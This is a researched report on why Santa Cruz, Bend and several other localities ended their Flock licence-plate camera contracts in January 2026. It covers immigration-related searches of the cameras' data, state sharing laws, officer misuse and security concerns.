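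Responding to the cancellations, a Flock spokesperson told Gioino that communities removing the cameras were doing themselves a disservice without dealing with the underlying concerns, and that Flock could configure its system to fit local laws and values. That is a fair point about places worried mainly about outside searches. But different sharing settings would not have solved the problem in Natick, where police were running a trial without the select board's knowledge.

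### Sunset Valley let its contract run out

Sunset Valley's council voted on January 20 not to renew its Flock contract. The Institute for Justice reports the count as 4-1. In his petition update *We ended the city's Flock contract, but* (2026), John Kestner, who campaigned against the cameras, credits dozens of residents who told the council they did not want "an untrustworthy and incompetent tech startup" watching them.

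Residents' comments on the City of Sunset Valley's *Sunset Valley City Council* page support much of his account. More than a dozen people wrote about the renewal, and none asked the council to keep Flock. Many praised the local police, and one called the department a model of community policing. But the residents distrusted Flock, fearing that hackers would get into its system or that the company would share or sell the data without the city's consent.

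Several commenters asked the city to look for another supplier, or for a system that kept the data under the city's control. Others opposed the technology itself. A resident of 40 years called Flock "and similar products" an unnecessary invasion of privacy. One couple argued that such a small city could not use the cameras responsibly unless it paid qualified people to oversee them, and doubted that the system would ever save it money. Only one comment raised immigration directly, and its writer feared that others would use the cameras to monitor immigrants and to pursue people over abortions.

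The comments are evidence of what the council heard before it voted, but they are poor evidence of what the whole city thought, because people who write to a council have usually made up their minds. Kestner says the council agreed with the residents, but he was campaigning for that result.

The city let its contract expire, apparently in February, rather than renew it. According to Kestner, most of the cameras were still running in May.

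### Los Altos Hills gave up about 40 cameras

Los Altos Hills, a residential town next to Palo Alto, had the largest system among the seven whose size is known. The town had already questioned the expense in December 2024, when two members of its technology committee reported that subscription costs had risen after three years. After reviewing all 40 camera locations, they found nine the town could do without, which would cut the cost to $93,000, according to the Town of Los Altos Hills' *LAH Technology Committee Draft Meeting Minutes* (2024). The sheriff and Flock advised against removing any. If the $93,000 was an annual fee for the remaining 31 cameras, each cost $3,000 a year, and all 40 would have cost about $120,000.

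The committee returned to the subject just before the council voted. The Town of Los Altos Hills' *Technology Committee Regular Meeting* (2026), the agenda for January 14, 2026, set aside 15 minutes for Trevor Chandler of Flock to discuss renewal. The next item was ways to reduce burglaries, including drone surveillance.

The council met the following day. Local News Matters' *Mountain View ends Flock Safety license plate reader contract* (2026) dates the council's vote to end the contract to January. The vote was probably on January 15, because the only January minutes on the council's February agenda were from that day's meeting. The committee had discussed renewal, which suggests that the contract was near the end of its term. If so, the decision was closer to a non-renewal than to the "early termination" recorded in the database.

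San José Spotlight gives privacy and data security as the reasons, and the database also cites privacy. A San Mateo County civil grand jury report mentions the town in a passage on public concern about data sharing between police agencies. None of these broad reasons is specific to immigration. Cost may also have been a factor, given the earlier attempt to cut the number of cameras, but this is only an inference from the committee's records.

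The council acted soon after a run of break-ins. On December 22, 2025, the Town of Los Altos Hills warned residents about several burglaries over the previous weekend (*Series of Residential Burglaries*, 2025). On February 10, the acting city manager, Cody Einfalt, reported two residential burglaries so far in 2026. The town's *City Council Regular Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that it planned to remove the cameras later that month. Until then, staff were watching conditions closely and working with a private security company to keep up patrols. The cameras were still up during all of these burglaries, so the burglaries are not evidence of what happened without them.

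Los Altos Hills has no police department and contracts with the Santa Clara County sheriff. County supervisors voted 3-2 on February 24 to stop the sheriff from using Flock as a supplier, as they approved a camera policy for Los Altos Hills, Saratoga and Cupertino, according to KTVU's *Santa Clara County votes against using Flock cameras*. Los Altos Hills had already cut its ties with the company.

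### Greenfield's entry gives only a lack of money

Greenfield, in western Massachusetts, "ran out of funds to pay for the cameras," according to the Institute for Justice, which gives no other explanation. A grant may have ended, possibly without the town making any choice about the cameras, or officials may have decided to spend the money on something else.

The database lists Greenfield as an early termination, although it has a separate category, "nonrenewal/defunding," for places that stopped paying. That label is not conclusive, because its labels are also loose in other cases. Westland, Michigan, is listed as an early termination even though its police chief decided not to renew. Greenfield therefore belongs on the list as a place that stopped paying for its cameras, but it is not evidence that residents or officials objected to them.

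### Pauses appear under later dates, or not at all

Seven is a minimum because the Institute for Justice's database leaves out governments that only paused their cameras. If a government later turns a pause into a cancellation, the database uses the cancellation date.

Windsor, Connecticut, may have paused its use of the cameras in January 2026, but that date is unproven. Its entry is for July 2026, when the town voted against renewing its contract "after an earlier pause." Gioino's March 3 article named Windsor among the places that had suspended or ended their use of Flock, so the pause began no later than early March. An assistant to the town manager told Gioino that the police had enjoyed a "cooperative relationship" with the company, and that the cameras had provided valuable information but were only one of the department's tools. The assistant made no complaint about Flock or immigration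 in that statement.

The cameras in Mountain View, California, went off on February 2, just after the January cutoff. In *Message Regarding Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Pilot Program*, police chief Canfield (2026) told residents the cameras would stay off until the council gave further direction. The city appears in the database only because the council then ended the contract instead of turning the cameras back on.

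Other cities also decided to pause their cameras before cancelling their contracts. Cambridge voted on October 20, 2025, to halt its cameras, but did not cancel until December 1, after Flock technicians had installed two more without the city's knowledge. Lynnwood, Washington, paused its cameras over federal access before its council voted in February 2026 to end the contract. Albany, Oregon, also paused before it cancelled in May. A list ordered by when cameras were turned off would put some of these cities in earlier months.

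### Why the published totals differ

An NPR story carried by Michigan Public gave a count of at least 30 localities through February 2026, while the Institute for Justice's database had 284 by October 22. Almost all of the difference comes from cancellations after February rather than from different counting rules. The database has at least 33 entries dated through the end of February 2026, 21 of them from 2025, which nearly matches the total in the NPR story.

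The two totals agree partly by chance. NPR counted places that had switched off their cameras as well as those that had cancelled contracts, which should make its total higher. But the Institute for Justice published its database later, in August 2026, so it could include cancellations that had drawn little attention at the time.

The rules for inclusion matter more for individual places. A city that switched off its cameras but kept its contract fits NPR's definition but not the Institute for Justice's. The database also excludes governments that moved to another supplier, because plate readers still monitor their drivers. But it includes Watertown, which never had a working camera, and Oceana County, Michigan, where the sheriff ended a 90-day trial after one week.

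The database is also inconsistent about what counts as one government. In September 2026, police agencies in Wisconsin issued a joint statement that they were ending their contracts, and the database lists five of them separately. But it has a single entry for the police and the county sheriff in Gunnison, Colorado, who both cancelled. Newport, Kentucky, and the city of Newburgh, New York, each appear twice. These errors are small relative to the total of 284, and they do not affect the seven January entries.

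DeFlock.org, an open-source project, maps individual cameras. In March 2026, Gioino put the number of plate readers on its map at more than 77,000. That figure cannot be compared with a count of cancellations, because the number of cameras per cancellation varies. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras with one vote, and Santa Cruz gave up eight. A camera can also stay on its pole after a city switches it off.

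Reports sometimes blur these categories. Gioino's article refers in one paragraph to more than 30 cities that had suspended or terminated their partnerships, and in the next to at least 30 that had cancelled their contracts. A photo caption includes Boston among the cities that had suspended or terminated their partnerships, but the article describes Boston's police only as demanding better terms. The San Mateo grand jury report includes Santa Clara County among places that had stopped using plate readers, but the county's February vote barred only Flock as a supplier.

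Gioino also connects the cancellations to public unease over a Super Bowl ad for Ring, Amazon's home camera company, that showed neighbors' cameras being used to search for a lost dog. The ad aired in February 2026, after all seven January decisions, though it may have added to the pressure on cities that were still deciding.

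## Why did Santa Cruz and Bend switch their cameras off?

Santa Cruz, on the central California coast, and Bend, in central Oregon, have the fullest public records of the seven January cases. Police in both cities had unknowingly given agencies across the country access to their plate data, but that access ended months before the cities decided to switch off their cameras. Officials made that decision because they had lost trust in Flock and feared what federal agencies might do with the data next, not because they knew of an ongoing leak.

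Santa Cruz's council voted to end its contract about six weeks early. Bend's city manager chose not to renew, and the city's council told staff to turn the cameras off while the contract ran out.

### Santa Cruz approved the cameras in 2023

In late 2023, Santa Cruz police asked the city council to let them lease 14 Flock plate readers for the city's entrances and main roads. They planned to cover the $84,000 cost with a grant from the Department of Homeland Security, according to Lookout Santa Cruz. Police Chief Bernie Escalante said officers would use the readers mainly to find stolen cars and missing people and to investigate serious crimes.

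Renée Golder, then vice mayor, argued hardest for the cameras. She called it "ridiculous" to worry about privacy when nearby Capitola already had cameras at its traffic lights. Councilmember Sandy Brown replied that a traffic-light camera records a plate only after a violation, while a plate reader records every passing car's. Mayor Fred Keeley asked for a delay because the draft policy let officers use the readers without reasonable suspicion or probable cause.

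A Flock representative assured the council that police could open the images only if there had been a crime and they supplied a case number. But outside agencies later ran hundreds of searches without a case number.

The Santa Cruz council approved the cameras on December 12, 2023, by 5 votes to 2. An earlier draft of the city's policy had Flock keeping the data for at least a year, but before the vote the city set a maximum of 30 days unless a court case needed the record. Keeley and Brown still voted no. Keeley told Escalante he trusted him completely, but he compared the cameras to the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that expanded federal surveillance, and said, "For me, this is a line," Lookout Santa Cruz reported.

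Councilmember Sonja Brunner supported the purchase. She said a plate photo was "not even used unless it's related to a crime or abduction," according to Good Times' *Santa Cruz City Council Approves License Plate Cameras*. One resident objected that the city had tested its first plate reader in Beach Flats, a neighborhood with many Latino residents.

The city ended up with eight cameras rather than 14. Its two-year contract cost $48,000, or $3,000 per camera per year, and was due to expire on March 27, 2026.

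### The police chief admitted illegal sharing

The controversy began in Capitola, which also used Flock cameras. On November 7, 2025, Santa Cruz Local reported that federal and out-of-state agencies had searched Capitola's plate data more than three million times in 2024 and early 2025. Police and sheriffs' offices had run at least 190 of those searches for ICE. A local group called Get the Flock Out was already campaigning against the cameras across the county.

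Eleven days later, Escalante told the Santa Cruz council that out-of-state agencies had been able to search his city's data too. Santa Cruz Local's *Out-of-state law enforcement accessed Santa Cruz Police license plate camera data* (2025) reports that he called the sharing illegal but unintentional. The agencies had access through National lookup until Flock disabled the feature for the city on February 11, 2025.

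It is less clear when the police found out. Good Times' *Eyes in the Sky* reports that city officials said Flock had notified California agencies on February 11, but Escalante said his department had learned of the problem only recently. These accounts can both be true if nobody read the notice closely or if it did not make clear that Santa Cruz was affected. The public admission came nine months after the notice.

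Escalante also told the council that nothing indicated any federal or out-of-state agency had used the city's data for immigration enforcement. Residents could not check this at the time. A researcher with Get the Flock Out, who gave only the initial D. for fear of retaliation, had requested the search records on November 3, and the city had not yet released them.

The city announced new limits at the same meeting. It temporarily left Statewide lookup and said it would consider other California agencies' requests case by case. Three weeks earlier, Escalante had said such reviews would be too much work because other agencies searched the city's data hundreds or thousands of times a day. Outside agencies would also have to pledge in writing to follow Santa Cruz's rules, and the city would publish quarterly reports on its own searches. Staff began drafting a contract amendment to bar use of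 the data for immigration enforcement.

### California police had searched for "HSI" and "ICE"

The released records pointed to a different problem from the one Escalante had described. Get the Flock Out counted more than 3,700 searches between June 2024 and August 2025, all by police in California, in which the stated reason included an immigration-related term. More than 2,700 of them mentioned HSI and nearly 900 mentioned ICE, according to Lookout Santa Cruz. The agencies included sheriffs in Los Angeles, San Diego and Orange counties and the police in Mountain View.

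Santa Cruz Local did its own analysis and found a similar number, nearly 4,000 searches by 32 agencies between June 2024 and October 2025. KQED's *As Federal Surveillance Grows, Santa Cruz Axes Powerful License Plate Readers* gives the period for roughly 4,000 searches as June to October 2025. The starting year is probably wrong, since Santa Cruz Local found few searches with immigration terms after July 2025.

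California police could make these searches without National lookup because Santa Cruz shared its data in-state, which state law allows. The February 2025 fix therefore left their access in place, and the city ended most of it only when it left the statewide system in November.

Many of these searches may have had nothing to do with immigration enforcement. Nearly three quarters cited HSI, which, as Escalante pointed out, also handles cases unrelated to immigration, and some entries seemed to concern drug cases. The roughly 900 searches that cited ICE are more likely to have involved immigration, though an officer could have written "ICE" to mean HSI, which is part of it. Many entries appeared to name a particular federal agent, which makes it more likely that the officer was searching on someone else's behalf. But the records didn't show whether the officer found a car in Santa Cruz or shared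 any information.

The count may also be too low. D. estimated that for about a quarter of all searches, the only reason listed was "some extremely general term".

### Did the searches break California law?

Senate Bill 34, one of two California laws that apply, was passed about ten years before these events. It bars the state's police from sharing plate reader data with federal agencies or with public agencies in other states, according to The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025). The ban applies whatever the purpose of the search, so police can't share the data with a Texas detective looking for a stolen truck or a Border Patrol agent looking for a migrant.

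Senate Bill 54, the California Values Act, is the state's sanctuary law. It limits the use of local resources to help federal immigration enforcement, so the purpose for which those resources are used matters a great deal.

Both the police chief and the city said the out-of-state access broke SB 34, though they disagreed somewhat about who was at fault. In a statement to Gioino, the city said Flock had told it that the company's "system architecture" violated state law. But SB 34 restricts what police agencies share, and Escalante accepted that his department had shared the data, even if unintentionally. He also said there was no evidence that any outside agency had obtained Santa Cruz records, Lookout Santa Cruz reported. The city still treated the open access itself as the violation.

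City officials said the same searches had also violated SB 54. This claim is harder to accept because Escalante said nothing pointed to immigration enforcement. The city may have meant only that the open system could have helped immigration agents, not that it did.

The legal question about the searches by California police mainly concerns the agencies that ran them. Santa Cruz could lawfully share its data with another California department. If an officer there then gave the results to ICE or HSI, that department would have shared plate data with a federal agency, which SB 34 forbids even in a drug case. Escalante's point that many HSI cases have nothing to do with immigration is therefore a defense under SB 54 but not under SB 34. Evidence that the results never reached a federal agent could be a defense under SB 34, but the logs don't show whether they did.

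In December, the city attorney's office was still working out which of the searches had been illegal. The state attorney general's office, which was already suing El Cajon over plate data, would not say whether it was investigating other agencies. The Markup had treated similar searches as clear violations, reporting more than 100 by Southern California agencies for ICE and CBP in one month. It also cited a 2023 finding by civil liberties groups that 71 California agencies had broken SB 34. Lapses like Santa Cruz's were common, which gave O'Hara and others reason to doubt that the law alone would protect the city's data.

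### Three council members gave up on amending the contract

The council had planned to consider the contract amendment on December 9 but postponed it to January. Before it came back, Golder and Councilmembers Susie O'Hara and Shebreh Kalantari-Johnson proposed ending the contract instead. They wrote in their report to the council that "risk cannot be adequately mitigated under the current vendor relationship and federal administration," according to Lookout Santa Cruz. They accepted that the cameras helped solve crimes and that some investigations would become harder. They were also open to another supplier that offered stricter access controls and independent audits.

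The proposal needed one more vote on the seven-member council. Keeley had opposed the cameras from the start, so it was likely to pass.

O'Hara had led the city's review since November. Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz could end Flock camera contract next month* (2026) reports that Flock's federal pilot program particularly troubled her, and that a call with Flock's chief executive left her unsatisfied about the program's purpose. She called the contract "way too risky" for the community's sense of safety, especially among immigrants. She credited local organizers with alerting her to the problems.

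Golder, who had called privacy worries ridiculous two years earlier, had changed her position the most. She said she was reluctant to take away a tool that police were using, but that "the perceived fear and distrust with the national administration is so strong" that ending the contract could help some residents feel safe. Her argument relied on people believing that Santa Cruz's data could be used to find an immigrant, whether or not anyone had used it that way.

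Kalantari-Johnson had also voted for the cameras. She told Lookout Santa Cruz that the political environment had changed and that she now knew more about the company. She said violations might have been happening earlier, but "they hadn't been daylighted."

On January 7, an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis during a large federal immigration operation. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, O'Hara called the killing another turning point. She described "absolute chaos" in Minneapolis and said it became clear to her that "we should in no way consciously be in this system at all."

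Her account suggests that the killing strengthened a view she already held. She had been pressing for limits on Flock for weeks, and the proposal to end the contract was public by January 8, so the three members had probably begun work on it before the shooting. Golder and Kalantari-Johnson spoke more generally about the federal administration and distrust of Flock.

### The council voted 6-1 on January 13

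About 50 people came to the January 13 meeting to oppose Flock, by Santa Cruz Local's count. Comments lasted more than an hour, and every resident who spoke wanted the city to drop the contract. Most also opposed hiring another plate reader company. Peter Gelblum, who chaired the county chapter of the ACLU, said a different supplier's data could be misused in the same way, and that the only way to protect the data was "to not collect it." He asked the city to cover or remove the cameras immediately.

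Sergeant Joshua Trog, president of the Santa Cruz Police Officers' Association, was the only speaker in favor of keeping the contract. He said residents' privacy concerns were valid but argued that losing an effective, well-regulated tool would affect officers' ability to work "with confidence, precision, and consistency." Escalante told the council how the cameras had contributed to arrests.

Brunner then tried to keep the cameras with a substitute motion. Under her plan, Santa Cruz would have shared data only with local police and agencies in adjoining counties that promised not to run searches for the federal government, and independent audits would have checked their compliance. This would have cut off the distant California agencies responsible for many of the HSI and ICE searches, though it still relied on partners to keep their word. No other member seconded the motion, so the council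 never voted on it.

O'Hara answered that good intentions in Santa Cruz were not enough. The question for her was "whether we can guarantee our data won't be used" against the city's values, and she did not think the city could. She also said that Flock's leaders had made too many mistakes and had too often dismissed valid concerns. A guarantee is a very high standard that few shared police databases could meet. But the rules the city adopted in 2023 had failed because of a setting its police did not understand, so promises of better rules were less convincing the second time.

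Keeley told KQED that the threat to civil liberties outweighed any benefit from a "flawed product." He doubted that the city would find a replacement for Flock that could protect privacy, and said he would probably vote against one if staff brought it to the council.

The council voted 6-1 to end the Flock contract, with Brunner opposed. It also told staff to look into bringing plate readers back if they found a supplier with stronger local control and privacy safeguards, which disappointed many of the people who had come to cheer the vote.

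Trevor Chandler, Flock's director of public affairs, repeated to KQED the company's argument that each agency controls its own sharing. That was more accurate for Santa Cruz in January than it had been a year earlier, because both lookups were now off. Flock had a weaker answer to the complaint that the city discovered its earlier exposure so late.

The contract ended on February 12, about six weeks before it would have expired, so the council's larger decision was not to renew it. Ending it early mattered mostly because it took the cameras out of use sooner. Lookout Santa Cruz reported that police stopped using the system immediately after the vote.

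### Bend began with the cameras open to the whole country

Bend's police started using Flock on June 4, 2025, as a one-year pilot paid for with a grant. They had four cameras, two each at the north and south ends of Highway 97. The contract was small enough that it did not normally need the council's approval, so Bend, unlike Santa Cruz, had no long public debate before the cameras went up.

National lookup was on for the first three weeks. Captain Brian Beekman, who oversaw the system, told The Source, a local newspaper, that the department thought the setting only let its own officers search beyond Oregon. He turned it off on June 25, when he realized it also let agencies elsewhere search Bend's cameras.

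Police Chief Mike Krantz later said the setting had been on "by default," and the department complained to Flock about that. Beekman's account is a little less favorable to the police, because he knew the feature was on and wanted part of what it offered. He didn't realize that the sharing ran both ways. Flock could have prevented the mistake with a safer default, and so could the department by finding out how the setting worked before the cameras went live.

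After that, the department shared data with other Oregon agencies. In December it restricted the system to "local lookup only" as an extra safeguard, KTVZ's Tracee Tuesday reported in *Bend City Council to discuss Flock automated license plate readers*. That month, Krantz told council members he planned to return to statewide sharing.

### A December petition put the cameras on the agenda

The campaign against the cameras grew out of arguments on Bend's Reddit forum. On December 6, resident Jonathan Westmoreland started an online petition to ban them. It had only 90 verified signatures when The Source reported on it, but Mayor Melanie Kebler had already joined the discussion.

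Kebler wrote on Reddit that Bend's police did not share data outside Oregon or with federal agencies. This was true of the settings in December but not of those in June. Her comment drew on talking points from the police spokesperson, Sheila Miller, and Kebler may not yet have known about the three weeks when sharing was open. Krantz told the council about those weeks in an email on December 15.

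The police wanted to keep the cameras. Miller said they had helped with several serious cases and that the department knew of no suspected misuse of its data. Miller also said the chief's advisory council, including members who had been uneasy about Flock, was "universally supportive" after a demonstration. That is the department's account of its own advisory group, and the wider public did not see the demonstration.

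The council discussed Flock on January 7, 2026, hours after the ICE agent killed Good in Minneapolis. Just before that discussion, Catalina Sánchez Frank of the Latino Community Association gave a presentation on immigration enforcement. She reported more than 1,000 deportations in Oregon since January 2025 and said that "the common theme is fear." She asked the city to consider the risk that ICE and DHS would abuse Flock data.

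City Manager Eric King then announced that Bend would not renew the contract. He said the city shared some of the "significant public concerns" about Flock's business practices. Councilmember Mike Riley spoke more directly about immigration. He worried that federal agencies would try to get the data, and he raised compliance with Oregon's sanctuary law (Styer Martínez, 2026, *Bend is the latest Oregon city to turn off Flock cameras*).

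Kebler gave a more practical reason. In remarks reported by The Source, she said that the contract was nearly over and that she might have wanted more discussion if it had just begun. She also cited residents' views and other Oregon cities' decisions to turn off their cameras or end their contracts. Her remark is direct evidence that decisions in places such as Eugene and Springfield influenced Bend.

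Beekman told the council that he considered some of the public's concerns "very valid," but that the discussion was incomplete without the cameras' benefits to public safety. The police said the next day that they would look for another supplier. Dropping Flock did not end plate reading in Bend, because about 70 patrol cars still had Axon dashboard cameras equipped to read plates.

### Bend probably held no formal vote

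Local reports describe the council's action differently. Styer Martínez calls it a "unanimous decision," and The Source later wrote that Kebler and the council "voted" to shut the cameras off. René Mitchell, the city's communications director, gave the most detailed explanation in KTVZ's *City of Bend turns off, will uninstall Flock license-plate reader cameras*. She said contracts under $250,000 typically do not go through the council. The city manager had decided not to renew, and the council agreed and "gave direction to turn the cameras off."

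Kebler similarly called the outcome a "direction to staff" at the meeting. The two accounts are consistent if every member supported the direction without a formal vote. This is the most likely reading, because Mitchell was explaining the procedure and the other reports were describing the result. Formally, Bend's decision therefore belongs with the city manager's non-renewal, although the cameras were turned off that week because of the council's backing.

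The Institute for Justice's database lists Bend as an early termination, which is also misleading. Kebler and other council members said the city could not terminate the contract and would not get a refund. Bend instead switched the cameras off by the afternoon of January 8 and left the contract to expire in May. In the terms used for other cities, this was a deactivation followed by a non-renewal.

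The database label probably reflects that the pilot stopped before its full year was up. But the database's figure of five months looks slightly high, because The Source gives the expiry date as May 1, less than four months after the cameras were switched off.

### The count of 279 searches came out after the decision

In February 2026, the Oregon Law Center, a legal aid organization, analyzed search records from several Oregon police agencies. It had requested Bend's records in November and received about 170,000. Marek's *Preliminary Public Records Analysis of ALPR Use* lists 279 searches of Bend's system in June 2025 that were connected to immigration agencies.

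| Who ran the search | For whom | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Border Patrol | Itself | 118 |
| Local police around the country | ICE | 82 |
| Local police around the country | HSI | 57 |
| Local police around the country | CBP | 22 |

Local police outside Oregon ran 161 of the 279 searches, though The Source reported that federal immigration officials had made all of them. No search in the table came directly from ICE or HSI, which fits Flock's timeline, in which HSI's pilot had ended by then but CBP's was still running.

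Krantz did not dispute that the searches had occurred, but he said they were nationwide searches, which every participating system logs, and were not aimed at Bend. Marek's figures support him. Eugene, Albany and Josephine County each logged exactly 197 Border Patrol searches and 141 searches for ICE that June, which is unlikely unless most were the same nationwide searches. Bend's lower totals are consistent with its system being open for only part of the month.

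Krantz also thought it "very unlikely" that anyone had obtained information about a Bend driver. Bend had only four cameras and a few weeks of data, so most nationwide searches would have found nothing there. But Flock did not keep a record of what outside searches returned at the time, so his view is based on the odds rather than a check of the results. Sánchez Frank said immigration enforcement in the area had been intense in June 2025. She found the overlap troubling but acknowledged that it was difficult to link the two.

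The council decided before the Law Center produced its count, so the count cannot explain the decision. Beekman had noticed the 118 Border Patrol searches while preparing the records, but he did not mention them in his presentation on January 7. Sánchez Frank said her organization had not known about them either, despite its direct contact with the police. Styer Martínez's article the next day reported that the data had been open to nationwide queries for three weeks. The public learned only later that immigration agencies had used that access.

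Kebler rejected the term "privacy breach" because to her it meant that someone had overridden security or gained unauthorized access. She was right that nobody had to break into the system, but for a resident worried about ICE, it made little difference whether the Border Patrol had bypassed the controls or the police had left access open.

### Did the searches break Oregon's sanctuary law?

Oregon has been a sanctuary state since 1987. Its law bars the use of state and local resources to enforce federal immigration law (Wilson, 2025, *Oregon's law enforcement entities report a 265% increase in immigration enforcement efforts*). Since 2021, public agencies have also had to report attempts by immigration authorities to get around the law (Jefferson Public Radio, 2025, *Oregon's law enforcement entities report a 265% increase in immigration enforcement*). Federal authorities asked Oregon agencies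 for help with immigration enforcement 95 times in the year to May 31, 2025, just before Bend's cameras went live. Agencies could refuse those requests, but Bend's police had no chance to refuse searches made through national lookup.

Whether Bend broke the law depends on what counts as using local resources. The city leased the cameras, and for three weeks the Border Patrol and police working for immigration agencies searched its system. But Bend's officers ran none of these searches, did not know about them at the time, and ended the access once they understood it. Some of the searches, particularly the 57 for HSI, may have concerned ordinary crimes.

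The Source wrote in early May 2026 that "a case could be made" for a violation. Later that month, it stated as fact that federal immigration authorities had violated the sanctuary laws. The earlier wording is safer because the later claim cited no ruling and treated the law as binding on federal authorities, when it restricts how Oregon's own agencies use their resources.

California's SB 34 made it illegal to share plate data out of state, whatever the reason for the search. Oregon did not adopt a comparable rule until March 31, 2026, when Governor Tina Kotek signed Senate Bill 1516, which limits sharing to agencies within the state. If that law had been in force the previous June, Bend would have broken it during its three weeks on National lookup, even if every search had been for a stolen car.

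## Were the residents' other objections sound?

In January, residents of Santa Cruz and Sunset Valley raised objections that did not concern immigration agencies. They feared hackers, disliked being recorded on everyday trips and distrusted Flock. Campaigns elsewhere also pointed to officers who misused the system and to searches connected with abortions and protests.

By January, residents could point to documented cases of officer misuse, an abortion-related search across state lines, and false statements by Flock. Their fear of hackers was more speculative. Some Flock cameras had been easy to break into, but none of the seven places is known to have lost plate records that way. Courts have mostly rejected the claim that the cameras are unconstitutional, though appeals continue.

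### Some Flock cameras were open to strangers

On December 22, 2025, the YouTuber Benn Jordan, working with 404 Media, released a video about how easily outsiders could get into Flock cameras. Bend residents shared it on Reddit two weeks before their council discussed the contract, Styer Martínez reports. Jordan said finding and opening the feeds took no expertise. A visitor did not "even have to type anything in" to see the people, vehicles and activity at the cameras' locations over the previous 31 days.

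That footage of people going about their business sounds like it came from the separate video cameras that Flock also sells, because Flock's plate readers take still pictures. So Jordan's video is good evidence that some Flock cameras lacked basic protection, but it does not show that outsiders could open the plate database.

Bend had only plate readers, so residents who cited the video were generalizing from one Flock product to another. That was partly reasonable, because Flock was responsible for securing both. Flock did not immediately respond to Styer Martínez's request for comment.

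Many speakers in Santa Cruz made the same argument. According to Santa Cruz Local, they cited reports of hacked cameras and warned that skilled criminals and federal agencies could get the footage.

The worry about logins applied more directly to plate data. *Flock haters cross political divides to remove error-prone cameras* (Belanger, 2025) reports that Senator Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois asked for a federal investigation of Flock in early November 2025. They alleged that it was "negligently handling Americans' personal data" by failing to follow standard cybersecurity practice. Anyone with an officer's password, like the federal drug officer in Palos Heights, could potentially search the plate records of thousands of agencies. Flock replied that credible allegations of abuse were negligible, which addresses how often people misuse the system but not how hard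 it is to break into.

The Institute for Justice says that Ledyard, Connecticut, moved to stop collecting Flock data in September 2026, with the police chief's agreement, "after a data breach." The institute's entry does not specify what was exposed or whose system failed, so it is weak evidence about Flock's security.

### Officers used the cameras to follow partners and exes

*The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, is the longest public list of misuse. It is separate from the institute's list of cancelled contracts. The database began on August 12, 2026, with more than 140 cases, according to the institute's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). By autumn it had 279.

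The total covers more than romantic stalking. It also includes other personal searches, mistaken stops and breaches of department policy, and one Georgia deputy is listed for searching for himself. It counts each officer separately, so three suspensions in Little Rock, Arkansas, are three incidents. Many entries are allegations, and some involve cameras from other companies. The institute has also sued over plate readers, which gives it a reason to want a long list. But the entries link to their original sources, and many of the cases led to a firing, a resignation or criminal charges.

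The institute used news reports and public records to compile a narrower list of officers who allegedly tracked current or former partners, people they wanted to date, or romantic rivals. Its *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) counts "dozens" of cases, most of them since 2024. According to the institute, nearly all the officers were charged and lost their jobs.

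Some of these cases were public before the January votes. In Revere, Massachusetts, near Watertown, police suspended an officer in 2025 for tracking a former girlfriend. In Katy, Texas, an officer was fired and indicted over more than 2,000 searches for an ex-partner in 11 months. But nearly 50 entries on the list are dated after January 2026, so residents who raised this risk in January had less evidence than they would have had by autumn. The dates are only approximate. One entry dated December 2025 describes searches that ran from January to August 2026.

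The list probably grew quickly more because detection improved than because behavior got worse. Reporters began looking for odd patterns in published search logs, and their questions led to arrests in Florida and Indiana. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a deputy had searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years before a reporter asked about it.

Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents listed in late August (Jarrett, 2026, *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*). Cases are easier to find there because prosecutors have charged officers specifically with misusing plate reader data and several departments ran audits, so the count doesn't show that Georgia's officers are the worst offenders.

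Flock's main safeguard against this kind of misuse is the audit log. The institute found that most of the stalking cases first came to light when victims complained, and only a few through internal investigations. In Milwaukee, the victims looked up their plates on HaveIBeenFlocked.com, a website that collects published audit logs, and found that an officer had allegedly tracked them nearly 180 times in two months. Internal audits did catch officers in Little Rock and in Habersham County, Georgia, in 2026.

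Several other cases involved poor control of accounts. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Akron, Ohio, an officer could still search Flock while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old boy. A former deputy in Oakland County, Michigan, is under investigation for allegedly using the system after leaving the job. Departments share the blame because they decide who has an account.

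No one knows how common misuse is. The 279 incidents are few for a system with more than 5,000 police customers, but vague search reasons hide an unknown number of others. In its Norfolk lawsuit, the institute found that officers gave "cj," "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

The objection was sound but not specific to Flock, so a city that changes suppliers still runs the risk that officers will misuse the cameras. A deputy in Key West, Florida, allegedly used another company's plate readers to find and pull over a woman he had met while working security on a TV set.

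### Searches over an abortion and protests

In May 2025, a Texas sheriff's office searched for a woman who had an abortion. This single incident is well documented, but the motive for the search is disputed. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the search covered 83,000 cameras, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

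Sheriff Adam King said the search was for the woman's safety and denied trying to stop her from leaving the state for an abortion. The Institute for Justice says that a deputy searched for her "at the behest of her abusive partner." King's office also asked prosecutors about charging her, which is hard to reconcile with a search that was only about her safety. The deputies may have had both aims.

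Whatever the motive, the search showed that police in a state that bans nearly all abortions could look for a woman using cameras in states where abortion is legal. Flock later extended its keyword filters to searches related to reproductive health care in states that forbid such searches, Michigan Public reports, but these filters have the same weakness as the immigration filters. Still, one case does not show that police regularly search for women who have had abortions, so the fear of more such searches concerns a possibility.

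The evidence on protests is harder to interpret. At a December 2025 council meeting in Flagstaff, a resident cited an Electronic Frontier Foundation analysis, which had found that a significant number of police departments searched Flock's network in connection with protest activity. A search logged only as "protest" could have been for a driver who hit a marcher, which is ordinary police work, or an attempt to identify people who attended, which would be a serious threat to political freedom.

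### Misread plates led police to the wrong people

Camera alerts can also lead police to confront innocent drivers. In September 2026, police in Lexington, Kentucky, went to a couple's home with guns drawn in the middle of the night because a Flock camera had misidentified their truck as one from a road rage incident. The same month, the Institute for Justice reported that police in DeKalb County, Georgia, had wrongly stopped a driver twice after cameras flagged her new car for insurance violations.

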